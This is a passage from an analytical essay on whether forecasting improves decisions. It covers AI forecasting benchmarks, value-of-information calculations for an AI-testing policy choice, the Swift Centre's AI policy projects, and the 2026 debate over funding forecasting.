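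Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits. Measuring the price change around a randomly chosen hour gives 0.007 bits, and only the top three models beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Choosing the best hour in hindsight would have given 0.129 bits, but no model could be expected to reach this because some large price movements are noise or complete surprises. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with an index of the models' general capability, though this is based on only eight models.

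Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market forecast whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. When they arrested two, the market rose from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux required a suspect to be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the arrests, so it scored 0.002 bits.

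A vague question can also score well if it resolves at the right moment. One market was on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4 generated a question about formal talks on restarting the group, while a much weaker model generated one about whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both questions resolved on the announcement of the group's return, and both scored 0.502.

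Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have moved the prices. They also report that 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because nothing happened before the deadline, which usually moved the market very little. They used past events, so they could not test the latest models without the risk that those models had already seen the answers. Models released since then should do better if the link with general capability holds. But a perfect score would show only that a model can find questions whose answers move market prices. The benchmark does not include clients or thresholds, so the question about faults would score higher than the one the minister needs.

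A client might instead ask a model which uncertainties its own forecast depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found that this works badly. For 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, they asked models to predict the cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which the models' forecasts would disagree. They then generated many forecasts of each event and compared the reasoning in pairs to find the real disagreements. The predicted cruxes matched these less often than they would have if the two lists had been shuffled at random.

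Missing information does not fully explain this, because for the basketball games the models predicted their cruxes from the same scouting reports they used for the forecasts. A model may name a factor that obviously matters, such as whether an airline facing bankruptcy has enough cash. But if all its forecasts make the same assumption about cash, that factor can't explain why they differ. Reber and colleagues recommend producing many forecasts and comparing them when the stakes are high. Their study used mostly small or openly available models, so stronger ones may do better.

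### When a forecast costs eight dollars

Generating many forecasts is now affordable. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replying to the essay on forecasting's funding, expects AI to make good forecasts on any topic more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, used FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system gave an answer of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Alexander thinks a human team would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars.

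On standard questions, cheap AI forecasts are about as good as expensive human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, but a more recent contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck.

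If anyone can buy a good probability for a few dollars, choosing the question becomes the scarcer skill. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that no benchmark measured this skill, and that in the company's own trials AI wrote ambiguous questions, assumed data that did not exist and missed the political context that makes a question useful. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that finding. The first two faults may soon disappear, since FutureSearch's agents already write resolvable questions in large numbers. The third is harder to fix, because much of the political context is known only to the client and her staff.

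AI could also help choose questions. The institute's chief executive points out that it can produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts, a task that would bore people, and so make cruxes easier to find. The minister's officials could use it to fill in the table above for hundreds of candidate questions and keep the few that might change her choice. But each row depends on a conditional forecast, and AI's skill at those is less certain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best human forecasters, and they were preparing a new test. If AI forecast that a developer's withdrawal would raise p to 50%, but it would really raise p only to 38%, the minister would be paying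 up to £1 million for an answer that could not change her decision.

### Disputed costs and new options

The arithmetic also needs figures that forecasters can't supply. *Information Systems in Management Science*, a journal article, says that defining the value of information is straightforward but applying the definition to real situations is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A minister may never have said how much she would spend to prevent ten deaths, and her colleagues may disagree with any figure she gives.

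Such a dispute can reverse the ranking of the questions. Suppose the minister's department thinks a serious incident would cost £200 million rather than £100 million. The threshold falls to 20%, so at today's 30% she should fund compulsory testing. News of a withdrawal is now worthless, because p will be above 20% whether the developer leaves or stays. The result on faults becomes valuable, because a clean result would lower p to 6%, at which point testing would cost £20 million to prevent only £6 million of expected damage. Learning that in time would save her £14 million, and the chance of a clean result is 25%, so the answer is worth £3.5 million. If she can't settle the cost of an incident, she can run the calculation with both figures and ask both questions.

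Valuing questions one at a time can also mislead, because two answers together could change her decision even if neither would alone. News of a fault would leave p at 38%, just short of the original threshold, and a second piece of bad news might then push p above it.

The calculation also takes the options as fixed. Suppose a forecaster writes in a rationale that much of the danger comes from two developers, and testing only their models would cost £5 million and reduce the risk by a quarter. If p is 30%, the expected cost of this option is 5 + 22.5 = £27.5 million, compared with £30 million for voluntary testing and £35 million for testing everyone. The idea is worth £2.5 million to the minister, more than the answer about withdrawals was, even though it does not change anyone's estimate of p.

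People who commission forecasts often value the work that goes into them, such as finding useful questions and bringing important disagreements into the open. The Founders Pledge researcher looked into a grant that set up a forecasting practice at an international security think tank, and almost everyone the researcher interviewed regarded good forecasts as something like a side effect of that work. Founders Pledge made the grant, and its researcher does not report any decision that the work improved. But if the interviewees are right, a client could benefit from a question even when none of its possible answers would change her choice.

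## AI policy: what has been tried, and whether it changed decisions

AI policy is a natural place to try decision-relevant forecasting because governments and companies have to choose safeguards before they know what the next models can do. The Swift Centre has described two attempts, one that began with a client and another that began with five questions anyone could turn into advice.

### Forecasts for Google DeepMind

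Google DeepMind had written tests of what an AI model can do, and asked the Swift Centre to forecast how future systems would perform on them and whether systems with those abilities would make AI a more prominent global issue. The centre says it chose forecasters with experience of AI, and that the company's staff could read their analysis on a shared platform, ask questions and clear up ambiguities during the work. Google DeepMind then included the final forecasts in a paper, probably its 2024 study of dangerous capabilities. If so, the forecasts are older than any current model. In its account, the centre does not name the paper or give the wording of the questions, the number of forecasters or their probabilities.

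The centre also does not say what the company was deciding. It may have been choosing when to start work on safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that starting this year rather than next costs an extra £2 million, and that a delayed release costs £10 million if a model passes a dangerous-capability test before the safeguards are ready. The company should start now if the chance of a pass within the year is above 20%, so a forecast of 30% rather than 10% would change its decision. Unlike the minister in the earlier example, a company that has tied its safeguards to a benchmark score cannot ignore that score.

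Such a company would also need an accurate forecast. In *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive admits to being underwhelmed by typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, because they often underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise. If the true chance of a pass is 30% and the panel says 10%, the company will wait, saving £2 million but taking on an expected loss of £3 million.

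The question about AI's global standing is harder to connect to a choice. It might have helped the company decide how much effort to put into talking to governments, but the Swift Centre reports a different benefit, that the paper circulated widely and strengthened the company's "position of influence". The company could have gained that influence without changing its plans.

### The AI Policy Challenge

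In February 2026 the centre launched the AI Policy Challenge, a competition to turn its forecasts into policy advice. Its forecasters answered questions on five topics:

- how independently the most advanced AI systems will be able to act
- how AI will change the British finance and IT workforces
- whether an "AI bubble" in the markets will burst
- whether G20 countries will adopt weapons that act without a human in control
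- whether language models will contribute to a biological threat

Entrants received the forecasts and rationales in March and had until 6 April to choose a forecast and write advice for a Secretary of State, the minister in charge of a British government department. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why. Newport supplied a template of a few pages, based on the advice he had seen ministers receive. The template covered the background, up to three options with their risks and costs, how the government would carry out each one, and a recommendation.

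The centre received 29 submissions and published them on an open dashboard. Judges from Britain and the United States, with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy, graded them. Newport singled out several entries, including one on how India could prepare for a crash in the AI chip market and another on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons.

The forecasters answered the questions before any minister or adviser had framed a choice, which is the wrong order by the centre's own standard. The organisers kept the questions broad so that entrants could interpret them freely, and tried to make them relevant to decisions by limiting them to the next 18 to 24 months. Ministers need forecasts about the near future, but a short horizon isn't enough, since many tournament questions resolve even sooner and give nobody a reason to act.

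This order also meant that the forecasters made only the first of Newport's two predictions, what is likely to happen. The entrants had to predict the effects of their policies themselves, because those policies did not exist when the forecasters answered. The centre could have asked the panel to forecast the result of each option in another round. With 29 entries of up to three options each, that would have required at most 87 conditional forecasts. At the $8 Alexander paid for an AI forecast, 87 would have cost about $700, although AI systems may be less reliable on conditional questions.

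A forecast can help people even when the forecaster does not know their choices in detail. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a government programme that sent forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. The researchers could not tell each farmer when to plant, because some had irrigation, hardier seeds or income from another job. They show that a well-calibrated probability then leads to better decisions than a yes or no. A farmer who would be ruined by a failed crop might refuse to plant at a 30% risk of a false start to the rains, while a neighbour with a second income might accept that risk.

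This is a good argument for giving the same forecast to the Indian and British governments and letting each apply its own threshold. But Aitken and colleagues knew what kind of decision the farmers faced, whereas the challenge's organisers left entrants to find the decision themselves. Aitken and colleagues chose the monsoon's start because earlier research had found that farmers change their plans in response to forecasts of it. They defined it as continuous rain that isn't soon followed by a long dry spell, which can kill young crops.

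The competition was also meant to give people who wanted to work in AI policy some practice. Newport, who runs discussion groups for a training course, says participants struggle to find anything useful to do afterwards, including some with experience in diplomacy or defence. The 29 submissions are reasonable evidence that the format attracts such people. When he announced the results, Newport said the centre would help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers. He named no official who had received any, and there is no public sign that an entry has since influenced a decision.

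### Getting in at the advice stage

Newport designed the competition around an account of how central governments make decisions. He divides the process into eight stages:

1. Identification: somebody notices an issue.
2. Oxygen: campaigners, researchers or companies publicise it.
3. Monitoring: officials start to follow it and discuss whether to take it further.
4. Escalation: officials write to senior leaders about it.
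5. Steer: the leaders tell officials to ignore it, keep watching or bring them options.
6. Advice: officials set out the options and recommend one.
7. Decision: the leader chooses.
8. Implementation: officials draft a law, write a business case or open a consultation.

Newport argues that most AI safety work stops at publicity. Researchers review the technical risks and add some general suggestions, but avoid the awkward parts of carrying them out. An official may have only 15 minutes to read a paper and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Newport would rather give that official finished advice or a drafted law, so that the idea keeps its meaning and priority as it passes between groups. He says finished work is more welcome because departments are short of staff and preoccupied with crises. He reports great success with this approach but does not describe a case.

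The argument depends on somebody in government wanting the advice. Officials normally write options after a leader has asked for them, and no leader had asked for any of the competition entries. Even an entry that looks like official advice may have to compete for attention with every other paper from outside. Newport accepts that earlier publicity is needed to create an opening. He also says that think tanks often owe their influence to their friends in power rather than to their reports. The Centre for Policy Studies, for example, has more influence when the Conservatives govern. If he is right, a well-written submission also needs a supporter in power.

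### The argument over results

Whether forecasting improves decisions became a public dispute in April 2026. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the play-money market Manifold, argues that effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. He contrasts this with donations that freed hens from cages or prevented deaths from malaria. He also thinks that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions instead of continuing to build platforms. His total is rough, but one commenter puts a single fund's forecasting grants in 2025 at $15.9 million, which at least makes the scale plausible.

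Newport agreed that platforms and research had received too much money, but said that funders had never properly supported applied work. He said that a couple of years earlier the Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials had been interested, but he could not raise enough money to run the workshops or to keep going through six months of procurement. As evidence that applied work succeeds, he cited projects with leading AI companies, current advice to a British minister's team on a central part of its policy, and a forthcoming secondment to an influential decision-making committee.

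Lack of funding would explain why there are so few results, but more money might not produce them. Newport did not name the minister or the committee, and said he could not go into specifics about the AI companies. His examples are evidence that important people want help from forecasters, but we can't tell from them what those people would have done without it.

A vendor who has sold forecasting software to more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks since 2006 replied that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Leaders ignored even forecasts of product demand, launch dates and budget overruns, which are plainly relevant to a company's decisions. The vendor thinks they did so because acting would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. This is one vendor's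 recollection, and a vendor has reason to blame the customer. But if it is even roughly right, better questions alone will not get leaders to use forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive made the largest claims of influence. According to *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the institute has informed leading AI companies' policies on which safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, and has advised senior American national security officials. Confidentiality prevents it from publishing most of the details. The chief executive says elsewhere in the dispute that the institute shows its case studies to its funders for assessment. This provides some scrutiny, but nobody else can check the funders' judgment.

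One of the institute's examples is partly documented in public. Forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about threats to humanity, predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The funder Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. The institute says it was told that the tournament had played a part in the idea, and the funder's public description cites the tournament. This is the best-documented link between a forecast and a decision in the dispute, although the forecast was made before anyone had framed the decision. The evidence does not show whether the funder would have made the same choice anyway.

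Even when forecasts are proven to have influenced a policy, they may not have improved it. One commenter replied that AI companies' safety policies are poor, and that the institute may have made them worse by relying on superforecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The chief executive answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Their agreement is reassuring, but both groups could be wrong, and the advice remains private. The chief executive also conceded that forecasting had had far less impact than he had hoped, and listed fitting conditional policy forecasts to decision-makers' needs among the big unsolved problems.

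Other participants in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* offered smaller examples. One thinks sceptical research on the prospects for lab-grown meat plausibly redirected millions of dollars to better animal welfare projects, while another doubts that the research pointed donors in the right direction. An economist described a more routine use. She asks for forecasts of an experiment's result before running it, to help decide how many participants she needs. The forecast greatly affects that number, because an effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect.

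The Founders Pledge researcher, who values the process of forecasting more than its numbers, thought it was too early to judge. They also objected to treating all forecasting grants alike, because helping an influential institution adopt good habits of judgment might be worth funding even if slightly better calibration is not.

The main forecasting fund under dispute in April had already closed, so the dispute did not cause the closure. An update dated 25 February 2026 in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools announced that the fund was winding down and would support fewer projects than planned. Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive from 30 March, but says it still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on advanced AI. Neither notice includes a reason for the closure.

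The same funder, Coefficient Giving, had been asking for something close to decision-relevant forecasting. It wanted forecasts to guide action, and said that most people wouldn't know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. It preferred conditional forecasts, such as the level of emissions under a particular carbon tax. It also invited tools that would break vague policy questions into measurable ones. This partly answers Newport's complaint that funders cared only about platforms and research, but the money was for AI software, and Newport wanted to put people inside institutions.

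### How to tell whether a forecast changed a decision

A good Brier score does not show that a decision improved, since a client may ignore an accurate forecast or already know what it says. The monsoon forecasts illustrate the second problem. Forecasters often judge them against a fixed historical average, which a new system could easily beat while still giving farmers less information than they already had. Aitken and colleagues found that in one part of India, if the rains have not begun by 26 June, the historical average gives them only a 9% chance of beginning in the following week, because in most years they would have started already. A statistical model that accounts for the rains not having begun, which any farmer can see, gives 42%.

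A client can start by recording what she would do without the forecast. For example, before the minister sees the panel's answer, she writes down that she plans to leave testing voluntary and would change her mind at 40%. If the panel says 45% and she then funds the tests, that is some evidence that the forecast influenced her. If she does nothing after the panel says 33%, the forecast hasn't failed, because 33% is below her threshold. The software seller suggests also getting leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect the decision, which would make it more embarrassing to ignore an unwelcome answer.

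A record of this kind cannot rule out other causes. A newspaper story or a call from the finance ministry might have changed the minister's mind. Researchers can address this by randomly choosing who receives a forecast. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes such an experiment by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion. They asked firms how fast they expected the economy to grow, then gave a random subset information about professional forecasts. The firms reported their revised expectations. Six months later they also reported what they had actually done, which matters because managers can change their estimates without changing their plans.

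The researchers would then need to know which changes to count. Aitken and colleagues argue for measuring decisions rather than results. A cautious farmer who hears that a drought is possible may buy hardier seeds that yield less in a normal year. If the year is normal, the harvest will be smaller, even though buying the seeds was sensible. Similarly, if the chance of an AI incident is 30%, the minister will probably see no incident whatever she does, and two years without one would be little evidence of whether she chose well. Decisions are also easier to measure precisely than harvests or incidents, which depend on many other things.

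The proof that a changed decision indicates a benefit assumes that people understand the forecast correctly. It also fits farmers better than politicians. A farmer bears the loss if the crop fails, but a minister might respond to a forecast by choosing whatever protects her from blame. Researchers studying ministers should therefore also check whether a minister's changed decision follows from the forecast and the costs she wrote down beforehand.

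Suppose officials change their recommendation between the first draft and the final version 10% of the time without a forecast and 20% of the time with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need about 200 decisions in each group. No minister makes 400 similar choices about AI, but a grant-making organisation or a licensing office might. Researchers could also give officials realistic invented cases. A World Bank document describes an experiment by Vivalt, Coville and KC (2025), who recruited 156 policy professionals at five workshops to study how they weigh local experts' advice against formal evidence. If a forecasting trial recruited that many people and each judged three cases, it would produce 468 decisions, although three answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of three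 people.

Eva Vivalt, an economist, also uses forecasts to plan her experiments. Her *Extended Bio* describes her as a co-founder of the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. During the dispute she said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in the field. She expects forecasts to be useful, but thinks the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasting will do nothing substantial with it.

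To test the Swift Centre's main claim, that the choice of question matters, researchers would have to give some officials answers to tournament-style questions and others answers to questions built around their decision. Comparing officials who receive forecasts with officials who do not would leave that claim untested. Researchers could also ask another group to write the questions and discuss their disagreements without seeing any probabilities. If that group changed its decisions as often as the officials who saw decision-relevant forecasts, clients could keep the discussion and avoid paying for the forecast.
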